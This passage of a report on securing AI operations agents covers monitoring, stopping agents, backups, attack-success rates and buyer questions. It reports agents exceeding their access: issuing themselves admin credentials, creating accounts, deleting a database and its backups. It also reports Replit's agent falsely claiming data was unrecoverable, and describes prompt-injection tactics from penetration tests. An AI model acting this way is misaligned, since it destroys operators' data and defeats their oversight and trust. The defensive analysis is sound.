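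A list of tool calls may not help either because, as Anthropic warns, it shows a theft as another successful, authorised request. Suppose the shop's agent rolls back checkout on Monday because of a real fault, and on Tuesday because a stranger told it to. Every field in the table above except the last could be the same on both nights. An investigator could use the last field to find the stranger's text, but only if the shop had kept that text and somebody had a reason to look.

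Alerts on unusual behaviour can provide such a reason. Microsoft recommends measuring how often an agent normally calls each tool and how much data it retrieves, then investigating large departures. If the shop's agent usually reads about 200 log lines a night, an alert should wake someone when it reads 200,000. But an attacker who has the agent copy 20 extra lines a night would have 600 after a month without causing a large departure. A serious outage would also set off the alert, since the agent would have good reason to read more.

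OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. A tripwire is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, and a typical one is a fake token in an old file. Any attempt to use the token is suspicious, so nobody has to work out whether the request was reasonable. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had searched for a token in files unrelated to its task, and a decoy might have exposed that search if the agent had found it first. A tripwire wouldn't detect the shop's bad rollback, because the rollback uses only the real release token.

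### When isolation hides the agent

Many companies run endpoint detection and response software on their employees' computers to monitor files, programs and network connections for signs of an attack. When corporate security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked Anthropic why this software couldn't see inside it. Claude ran in a virtual machine, which isolated it from the rest of the computer but also blocked the security software from monitoring it. The software could detect only one opaque program running a virtual machine.

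Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators export Cowork's event logs after the fact, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. Exported logs show which files an agent changed, and they can be used for a thorough review that would be too slow to run while the agent works. Unlike exported logs, live monitoring can help someone stop an agent partway through a task, but it needs a connection that stays up and a person or program ready to act on alerts, including false ones.

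A company could instead put the security software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained administrator rights there might switch it off. Cowork's proxy has the same weakness. Sensors at the boundary are harder for the agent to reach and can record every request that leaves, but they miss what happens to files inside. OpenAI is combining sensors on the host machines with separate monitoring of the network and of account activity.

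The monitoring system's own credentials need protection too. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment read 956 stored secrets, and some of them belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Moving an agent to the vendor's servers does not solve the monitoring problem. Cowork now runs on Anthropic's servers by default, so the customer's security software has even less to inspect on the laptop, and the customer depends more on the records Anthropic supplies.

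### The flaw that let outsiders listen

Detailed records and live views of an agent are also valuable to an attacker. Yanir Tsarimi of the security company Enclave found a flaw in Azure SRE Agent that let outsiders see agents' conversations and the output of their commands. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to improper authentication.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and scored it 8.6 out of 10. It had fixed the flaw on its own servers by the time it published the advisory on 2 April, so customers had nothing to install. It listed no known exploitation.

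The score is based on the assumption that an outsider could read information but not change anything. Read access alone is still serious for an operations agent, because its command output can include customers' data or a password that someone logged by mistake. Eavesdropping doesn't require the agent to do anything, so the agent's own audit log probably wouldn't have recorded it. Customers have to rely on Microsoft's statement that it knew of no eavesdropping.

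By August, Microsoft had disclosed a second flaw in the same product. *CVSS 9.9 Flaw in Azure SRE Agent Breaks OBO Flow* (Callahan, 2026) describes it as a missing authorisation check that let attackers exceed the limits on the agent's authority, with no patch that customers could apply themselves. If customers of a hosted agent learn of such a flaw before the vendor has fixed it, they can only reduce the agent's permissions or turn it off.

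The shop can limit what an eavesdropper would get by keeping personal data out of the record, as it does with its other logs, and by deleting old records on a schedule. But if it deletes them too early, an investigator may have no records to examine. The missed incident at Anthropic went undiscovered for about seven months, which is longer than many companies keep detailed logs.

### How quickly someone has to respond

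After the July breach, OpenAI published targets for its internal monitoring. The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 27 June the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the run. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason to let it continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

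OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident closely.

A 30-minute target can be measured from different starting points. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI system reviewed its coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion. If an agent worked for eight hours and did something harmful in the first hour, that review might come more than seven hours after the harm. The newer target is measured from when a monitor flags the activity, which is much better for long sessions, although it doesn't include the time the monitor takes to flag it.

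OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system as it stood in late October. Probes that read signals inside the model run first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation before people respond. Checks that need little compute can therefore cover most of the traffic, and those that need more are saved for suspicious cases. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, written for the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that the version running in July had gaps in its coverage.

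Even if everything works, noticing a problem and deciding what to do can take an hour. That is fast enough to interrupt an agent that spends several days searching for a way out, but far too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so monitoring can't replace narrow permissions or backups.

### Four ways to stop an agent

Stopping an agent can mean several different things, and each of them leaves something running.

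| What responders do | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | New requests from this copy of the agent | Jobs that other systems have accepted, valid tokens, and any schedule that starts the agent again |
| Revoke its credentials | New requests that use those credentials, including a thief's | The process, accepted jobs, and any accounts or tokens the agent has created |
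| Cut its network | Requests and data leaving the sandbox | Work inside the sandbox, accepted jobs, and copies of the tokens elsewhere |
| Cancel queued work | Jobs that haven't started, and sometimes those in progress | The agent, which can queue the same jobs again |

When stopping an agent, it is easy to forget the work it has already queued in other systems. When the shop's agent requests a rollback, it hands a job to the release system, which has its own credentials. Even if an engineer ended the agent's process and revoked all three of its tokens a second later, the release system would still finish the job. Cancelling a rollback midway is also risky, because it may leave half the servers on the old release and half on the new one. The release system should either complete such a job or reverse it.

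OpenAI's response shows that revoking the credentials agents were given may not be enough to cut off access. Responders revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but on 19 July agents based on a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential. In that situation, revoking tokens doesn't help until someone also replaces the key that makes them valid. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Revoking the original credentials would have left these accounts in place.

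The order of the steps depends on what is causing the harm. On 5 July, OpenAI cut off the agents' route through the package service before it revoked their credentials, and kept a copy of the service's storage as evidence. Two weeks later, it began by stopping the hacking tests that were running. Early on 20 July, responders shut down workloads the agents had started and removed their accounts. The same day, OpenAI stopped the test from starting again anywhere and at first blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes. It also rebuilt the compromised cluster, because nobody could be sure they had found every change.

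Stopping the tests first made sense because the agents held credentials that OpenAI hadn't issued and couldn't list. The shop knows exactly which credentials its agent has, and the broker holds all of them, so it can use a different order:

1. Close the agent's session at the broker, which cuts it off from all three tokens at once. If anyone may have copied a token, revoke that token too.
2. Cancel or reverse the jobs waiting in the release system.
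3. Cut the sandbox's network. If data is leaving, do this first.
4. Save the agent's files and records, turn off the schedule that starts it, and end the process.

Ending the process comes last because it can destroy evidence and because the agent can't do much more harm after the first three steps. An engineer who doesn't yet know which tokens the agent has should end the process much earlier and accept the loss of evidence.

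Several agents working together are harder to stop than one. In *AI agents are talking, are you listening*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks whether a security team could shut down a whole chain of agents in real time, as it might end a human user's session. If one agent has already passed its task to another, revoking the first agent's access doesn't stop the second. The alliance notes that most organisations haven't built the monitoring needed to see such a chain.

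Responders also need to know which agents exist. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025) describes a registry where administrators can look up their organisation's agents and quarantine unapproved ones, so that they can't connect to other agents or to company resources. Unregistered agents are the hardest to stop, and Microsoft had not yet released the feature for finding them when it announced the registry.

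### Replit and the database that came back

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from users' descriptions, deleted a live database of records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The project belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the service and writing about it publicly. He had told the agent to make no more changes.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. The deletion was a failure of permissions, but the false report could have done as much harm, because someone who believed it might have given up or started overwriting what was left.

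Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent testing changes would no longer work on real data. Replit also began work on staging environments and on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan without changing the code. Masad pointed out that Replit already had backups and a way to restore a project with one click.

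The separation is the most important of these repairs because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. Writing about the Replit case, NHIMG, a group that works on the security of accounts used by software, similarly argues that checking an agent's identity isn't enough without limits on where it can use its authority. But separation only protects against mistakes made during development. An agent that repairs live systems needs some access to them, so backups matter more than separation for that agent.

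### Backups, staged changes and rehearsals

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. The agent at PocketOS could delete the backups, so the company lost them along with its database. The shop should keep its copies in a separate account, with credentials that neither the agent nor the release system holds, and set the storage to refuse all deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days. Even an administrator's token couldn't delete them during that time. The lock will also stop the shop from erasing a customer's data early, so the shop should consider its privacy obligations when choosing the period.

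The less often the shop backs up its database, the more orders it can lose. If checkout takes one order a minute and the shop makes a backup every hour, restoring the latest backup could lose up to 60 orders. Copying every change as it happens would reduce the loss, but it would also copy a mistaken deletion, so the shop must be able to restore the database to a moment before the mistake. The shop also needs to keep old backups, because if an agent damages orders for 31 days before anyone notices, every backup from the last 30 days contains some of the damage.

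Staging a change limits how much there is to recover. The shop could apply a rollback to 5% of its customers and check the results before continuing. This works well at noon, but at three in the morning, when the shop gets one order a minute, 5% of customers place about one order every 20 minutes, and the shop would wait a long time for evidence. It could instead test the old release on a copy of the database before any customer uses it.

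A company also has to practise restoring its data. A backup can be incomplete, or encrypted with a key that nobody can find, and a restoration that should take 20 minutes may take six hours. Once a month, the shop could restore the previous night's backup to an empty system, time the work and check that the orders match. Lemkin only found out that the rollback worked during the emergency, after an agent had told him it wouldn't.

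### A bad rollback, from alert to restoration

Suppose an engineer at the shop changed the order database by hand on Monday and forgot to record it. The release system therefore treats the previous release of checkout as safe. In fact, that release no longer saves delivery addresses properly, and it blanks the stored address of any returning customer who places an order. With invented times and one order a minute, Tuesday night might go like this:

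| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:02 | Checkout starts to fail, and an alert wakes the agent |
| 3:06 | The agent requests a rollback. The fixed rule finds no recorded database change, and the second model approves |
| 3:08 | The old release goes live and the errors stop. The agent writes in its summary that it has fixed checkout |
| 3:20 | A separate program that checks new orders finds 12 with no delivery address, and phones an engineer |
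| 3:24 | The engineer closes the agent's session at the broker and cancels a rollback still waiting to run on the standby servers |
| 3:26 | The engineer takes checkout offline, with 18 damaged orders in the database |
| 3:45 | The trace ID leads the engineer from the alert to the rollback, and a comparison of the two databases reveals Monday's change |
| 4:15 | Checkout reopens on the newer release |

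The alarm at 3:20 has to come from a program that checks the orders themselves. The agent was judging its work by the error rate, which had fallen to zero, and every ordinary measure of health also indicated that checkout was working. Without that program, the engineers would have started work at eight and read that checkout was fixed, when 292 orders had already been damaged. If noticing the problem and deciding what to do had taken only an hour, as OpenAI's targets allow, the number would have been about 60.

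The newer release still has the fault that triggered the agent, so going back to it doesn't finish the repair. The engineer turns off the feature responsible, tests the change on a copy of the shop and then reopens checkout for everyone.

The database needs more care, because restoring the whole 3:00 backup would erase every order placed since then, including 18 that customers have paid for. The engineer instead restores the backup to a separate machine. Seven of the 18 orders came from returning customers, so the engineer copies their addresses back from that copy. The other 11 customers were new, so no backup contains their addresses. The payment company has their billing addresses, and in the morning someone emails each of them to ask where to send the parcel.

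Before the next night, the shop has to decide whether the agent can work again. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a review mode for Azure SRE Agent, in which the agent asks before it acts. The shop could use something similar until its release system can detect database changes that people make by hand. Its agent would still read the logs and propose repairs, but an engineer would have to get up to approve each one.

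## What tests, standards and official guidance can show

The shop learned only after a rollback had damaged 18 orders that its release system missed database changes made by hand. A company can look for such faults before its agent starts work by testing how easily planted text misleads the model, having testers attack the whole system, or having an auditor examine its procedures.

| Evidence | How someone gathers it | What it can tell the shop | What it leaves unproved |
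|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the model | Plant instructions in sample tasks and count how often the model follows them | How easily a stranger's log line could steer the agent | How much harm the agent could then do with its tokens |
| Test of the system | Try to get past the sandbox, permissions and approval gates | Whether the restart token can delete a service | Flaws the testers didn't find, and anything that has changed since |
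| Audit of the organisation | Read policies, interview staff and check a sample of records | Whether engineers review the agent's tokens on schedule | Whether tonight's token has the right permissions |

None of these would reliably have caught the shop's fault. A test of the model would have missed it because nobody deceived the agent. Testers attacking the system would have found it only if they had thought of changing the database by hand. An auditor might have noticed that the shop had no procedure for recording such changes, but even with a good procedure, an engineer could have forgotten to follow it.

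### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a model to do what the attacker wants. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports a rate of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. These figures come from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

If each of 100 independent attempts had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The reported figure is lower, but rounding alone could explain the gap. A true rate of 0.055% rounds to 0.1% and gives about 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

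The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a model resists every attack in 95 of 100 test scenarios, while 2% of attempts succeed in each of the other five. The average success rate per attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will probably have broken four or five of the weak scenarios and none of the strong ones, so the overall success rate is about 4.3%. Learning from failures would raise that rate by making later attempts more likely to succeed.

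Real results can differ greatly from the simple formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for prompt injections against an older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth.

A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, and nobody can reliably calculate the rate for many attempts from the rate for one. This matters to the shop because anyone who can type in its address form can try again. If each attempt independently had a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. The stranger usually can't see what the agent did with each attempt, which makes the attack harder to improve, but the single-attempt rate still greatly understates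 the risk.

### One model with rates from 0.2% to 91%

Anthropic has since retired the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 figures because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. It now uses a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart helped develop the new benchmark.

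Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, gave a success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These figures can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.7, which come from a different test. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

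OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from its own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the shop, because strangers write in its logs but never talk to the agent. TechRepublic also warns that neither rate is the probability of a breach in a live system.

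Results for Claude Opus 5 show how much depends on the test:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Success on a single attempt, or share of all attempts | Success after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect-attack benchmark, July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| The same benchmark with more scenarios and attacks, September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Automated attacker on coding tasks, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each |
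| The same attacker, September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 scenarios |
| A stronger automated attacker, September | 90.93% | 40 of 40 scenarios |
| The stronger attacker, with Anthropic's checks on tool results turned on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 scenarios |

Neither the 0.2% nor the 91% is a forecast for the shop. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, whereas a real attacker usually knows the target less well and risks detection with every attempt. In the last two rows, the checks on tool results cut successful attempts by about four-fifths, but the attacker still got through at least once in every scenario. If one success is enough to steal the customer list, the shop should look at the share of scenarios with at least one success, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded.

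Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true failure rate may be above zero. In a July test of browser tasks, Anthropic found that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on, in 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could succeed in about 2% of real scenarios and the test could still have found none by chance.

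These prompt injection tests also cover only one kind of failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted prompt injection about as well as Opus 5 or better. But without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests from its own user less often than any other model in the comparison. An agent that scores well on injection tests could still help a dishonest engineer harm the shop, or misread the logs.

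Developers also choose how to present their results. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* object that Anthropic put a reassuring headline above results showing weaker resistance to injection. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both developers had published the bad numbers, so readers who went past the summary could find them.

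### Penetration tests of two agent products

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system as an attacker would. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether commercial products, with stricter coding standards and formal reviews, had the same weaknesses.

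The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. The testers had its code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and they attacked an isolated copy. They considered two attackers: an outsider who could only file bug reports and view code, and an owner who could also change the code.

The outsider's access was enough to compromise the assistant. When a bug report contradicted the code, the assistant often believed the report, so a false report could lead to a faulty repair. The testers could also hide instructions in a report's formatting, where the assistant would read them but the developer who approved the job would not. From there they took control of the assistant's container, which could reach internal storage holding copies of customers' repositories, including ones the attacker had no right to see.

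The testers acted as an ordinary user of the second product, which let users build and publish their own agents. The service was meant to run users' code, so they tested whether that code stayed confined. The container didn't restrict outgoing connections, and it held certificates and details of internal services. Files from one session remained available in later ones, so one user might read another's data. The model identified one piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Better training wouldn't have fixed the problem, because a debugging feature let users run code without involving the model.

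Afterwards, the testers asked the developers which protections they had been counting on:

| Protection | Why it failed | Recommended repair |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval, which one team treated as consent to anything the agent did | The user couldn't see the hidden instructions | Screen text before the agent reads it, and check each tool request against a policy |
| A list of permitted commands | Some permitted commands could start programs that weren't on the list | Treat all code the agent runs as untrusted, and have the operating system restrict its files and system calls |
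| The existing cloud security | The monitoring trusted requests from internal services, and the agent was one | Limit outgoing connections, tie access to the user and the task, and record the agent's own steps |

The two tests show that capable testers could find serious faults that formal review had missed. Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and both tests are more than a year old. If the testers had found nothing, the result would have been harder to interpret, since the product might have been secure or the testers might have run out of time.

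Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, to see whether practice had improved. It had many more defences, but its main session still ran outside any sandbox by default, usually with all the user's privileges. Its developers had reported formal verification, a mathematical check that software meets its specification, for several components. By the time of the review, the repository for that work was gone and the details were unknown, so the report is weak evidence that those components meet their specifications.

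### Testing on a copy, and again after every change

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that a live agent attacked during a security test can message real users, change live databases or keep the testers' instructions in its memory, where they may influence its later work.

AWS recommends testing a separate copy of the agent with its own memory, tools and credentials. Before each test, the company should write down which systems are in scope and which are not, then enforce that boundary with network rules and permissions. It should keep the test credentials in a vault and replace them after every test, because copies may survive in logs or in the testers' report. It should also check the access records for any use it can't explain. If several agents work together, AWS advises testing each link between them before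 testing the whole chain.

A test copy has to resemble the live system closely enough for the results to apply. Giving the copy its own credentials makes this harder. If the shop gives its test agent a correctly limited restart token, the test will pass even if the live token carries an administrator role. An engineer has to compare the two tokens' permissions as a separate check, which doesn't require a simulated attack.

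Results also go out of date quickly. In the table for Opus 5, the same automated attacker's success rate rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, although the model had the same name. The September test included a safeguard that passes suspected hacking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model gave 57% of the answers in Opus 5's runs, which probably explains most of the rise.

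The effect was clearer for Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic's protection against misuse had made its agents easier to deceive in coding tasks, but it made almost no difference on the broader benchmark. Both results would have been hard to predict without running the tests.

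A company should therefore test again whenever the model, the instructions, a connector, a permission or a safeguard changes. The vendor may make some of these changes, so the company needs to hear about them. Hiring people to attack the system every time would cost too much, but many checks can run automatically. The shop could run a script that uses the restart token to try to delete a service on the copy, and raises an alarm if the platform allows it. The shop could also replay a few hundred known malicious log lines.

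Such a script finds only old faults that have come back, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The shop still needs people to attack the system, perhaps once a year and whenever it gives the agent a new kind of power.

### The six agencies' guidance

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, together with two from the United States, published their joint guidance on agents. It sorts the risks into five categories:

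| Category | What can go wrong | How it might look at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | The restart token carries an administrator role |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The platform checks the agent's permissions once, at start-up, and misses later changes |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | The agent keeps checkout running by turning off a security check |
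| Structure | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent reports the wrong fault, and another rolls back a healthy release |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which part of the system caused an action | The log names the agent but not the text that led it to act |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Their example is a purchasing agent with wide access to finance, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only once, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments while the logs look normal. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at every request, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them, and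 never letting an agent change its own privileges.

They also want companies to sort actions by impact and reversibility, much as the shop did. A person should approve the most consequential ones, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could exempt its own actions from review. Companies should also be able to return the agent to an earlier version if it starts to behave unpredictably.

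The agencies recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and giving the agent more access and independence only as results justify it. The shop could let its agent read logs for a month, then allow restarts, and add rollbacks last. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

The guidance's rule that agents should do only low-risk tasks is not fully consistent with its advice on powerful credentials and high-impact actions, which such tasks wouldn't involve. The agencies also note that critical infrastructure and defence organisations already use agents. They probably expect many readers to go beyond the low-risk rule and want them to have some protection when they do.

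The agencies' guidance is a recommendation with no legal force of its own. A disclaimer describes the material as general and not legal advice, and rejects liability for losses. A customer could make parts of the guidance binding by writing them into a contract. After an accident, a court or an insurer might also ask why a company had ignored it.

### Standards, certificates and the White House accord

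The agencies describe the standards for securing agents as immature. Three documents that a vendor might mention do quite different jobs.

NIST opened its project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper on how existing methods of identifying software and granting it permissions could apply to agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assigns responsibility for them and assesses their risks.

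| Document | Status | What a vendor can truthfully claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | A proposal for a project, not a standard | That its design follows the ideas under discussion | Whether the design will match any later standard |
| OWASP's list for agents | A published, voluntary list of risks | That it has considered or tested for each risk | How thorough the tests were, since OWASP doesn't certify products against the list |
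| ISO/IEC 42001 | A published standard with outside certification | That an auditor found its management system met the requirements | Whether a particular agent is secure |

Only the ISO standard leads to a certificate, which covers a vendor's management processes. A certified vendor could still ship an agent whose container can reach the internet, if it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. A certificate may also cover only part of a company, so the shop would have to check that the certificate includes the product it is buying.

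OWASP's list for AI agents addresses the technical problem more directly. It covers hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory, which makes it a useful checklist for testers. The agencies say an older OWASP list, written for language models in general, may miss attacks specific to agents, and they include the newer list in their suggested reading.

In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they have until the end of the month to do both, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

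As announced, these audits cover the developers' own controls, not their customers' deployments. An auditor at Anthropic might examine how the company decides to release a model, but would have no reason to look at the permissions on the shop's release token. The shop should assume that nobody will check its set-up unless it arranges a check itself.

### Whether the caution costs too much

A company that follows the six agencies' guidance closely will give up some benefits. If the shop's agent may only read logs, an engineer has to get up for every failure, and a tired engineer, like an agent, can make a bad repair. Suppose waiting for the engineer adds 40 minutes to each of two outages a month. At one order a minute, the shop loses 80 orders a month that an agent with a restart token might have saved. The agencies don't estimate such losses.

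The agencies say nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to weigh it against efficiency. They consider current evaluation methods sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real conditions, and they note that models may behave differently when they are being tested. An ordinary set-up mistake also does more damage when an agent acts independently. Until methods and standards improve, the agencies advise companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

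Good safeguards can also speed up adoption. Bengio and colleagues report that uncertainty about agents' reliability and security has become a barrier to using them, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. But they find that the evidence behind the recommended practices varies a lot, and that the largest gaps concern systems of several agents and the outside components that agents depend on. Asking every company to meet every recommendation would therefore create some work with no proven benefit.

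The agencies' case is strongest where a loss would be permanent. Preventing eighty lost orders a month is a poor reason to risk the order database, but it fairly well justifies allowing an agent three restarts per alert. The shop's platform can enforce that limit, and an engineer can review the restarts in the morning. The agencies' advice to classify each action by its impact and reversibility supports that choice better than their blanket rule about low-risk tasks does.

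## What to ask a vendor before deployment

The shop can limit its agent to three restarts per alert because it sets the rules on its own cloud platform. If it buys the agent from a vendor, other companies will decide where the agent's code runs, which model it uses and where its credentials are kept. The shop has to find out what those companies have done and which settings it can still control.

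### Who controls what

In its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, divides responsibility among four parties in an example where an attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a database. The model maker is accountable for the model's vulnerability to such attacks and for documenting that weakness. The cloud host is accountable for keeping customers' systems apart, and the chatbot's developer is accountable for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The company that deployed the chatbot was responsible for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for planning for incidents.

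The shop's agent divides in much the same way:

| Party | What it controls | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The model's training, the documents about its weaknesses, and the timing of new versions | A release token with too many permissions |
| Agent vendor | The agent loop, the sandbox, the handling of credentials, the approval gates on offer and the agent's own log | An engineer who approves everything |
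| Cloud host | The machines, the barriers between customers, and the roles and scopes on offer | A shop that picks the administrator role |
| The shop | The permissions it grants, the connectors it turns on, the people who may instruct the agent, and its backups | A flaw in the vendor's sandbox |

One company may fill several of these roles. Microsoft, for instance, supplies both Azure SRE Agent and the cloud it runs on.

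CoSAI's main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, but for highly autonomous agents, the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for what the agent does. The shop's agent is probably highly autonomous in this sense, since it works alone at night and involves people only in exceptional cases. CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law, so the shop's contract should specify who investigates, who repairs the damage and who pays.

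A contract can't shift all responsibility to the vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything an agent does and can't delegate that accountability. The operations agent's owner would most naturally be the shop. Customers are unlikely to care which supplier was at fault. CoSAI cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares.

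The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers and users. The forum represents large AI developers, who have an interest in sharing that responsibility. But the PocketOS deletion supports the claim, because the model, the hosting company's set-up process and the customer all contributed to the deletion.

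Several settings are safe only if the shop makes them so:

- The permissions on each of the three tokens.
- The list of people and programs that may give the agent instructions.
- The network mode and the connectors, where the vendor offers a choice.
- The actions that need approval, and the engineer who answers the phone at night.
- The personal data that goes into the logs.
- The backups, and the account that holds them.

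A vendor can provide a list of the people allowed to use an agent, but the company has to fill it in, and companies often neglect this. NVIDIA's testers found that the most common failure in the agents they assessed was a lack of control over who could use them. Several agents held individual users' credentials, yet anyone authorised on the internal network could reach them. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.

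### What vendors already disclose

A vendor's public documents may not answer all of a buyer's questions, especially those about safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent agents, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (about 17%). Of the 240 entries on safety, testing and incidents, 135 (56%) were empty.

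| What the researchers looked for | What they found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| A sandbox or virtual machine | Documented for 9 |
| Results of the vendor's own safety tests | None disclosed for 25 |
| Testing by outsiders | No information for 23 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20, and missing for 4 that act on their own |
| Monitoring of use | None for 12, or only a notice when the user reaches a usage limit |
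| A programme for reporting security flaws | In place for 18 |
| Compliance with a security or management standard | No standard documented for 5 |

Vendors published compliance certifications much more readily than test results. HubSpot's business agents are typical. The company lists several certifications and reports that an outside firm did a penetration test, but gives neither the method nor the results. The largest gaps were in the 13 products for businesses, the category a company would be choosing from when buying an agent for its live systems. Of the safety entries for these products, 66% were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

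An empty entry doesn't prove that a control is missing. The researchers used only public information and ran no tests, and a vendor may share more with a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% responded and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The count describes the market on 31 December 2025, so some of these vendors have probably published more since. It also excludes agents built for a single field, such as the one the shop wants.

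### Isolation, identity and secrets

The buyer needs to ask for evidence as well as answers. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) pairs its questions with signs of a good answer and a list of what to put in writing. GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026), written for American public bodies that buy cloud products, adds that the vendor should send an engineer who knows how the product works, not a salesperson. For an agent with credentials, the buyer should also ask the vendor to show the controls blocking an action.

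| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer that needs a follow-up | Drawn from |
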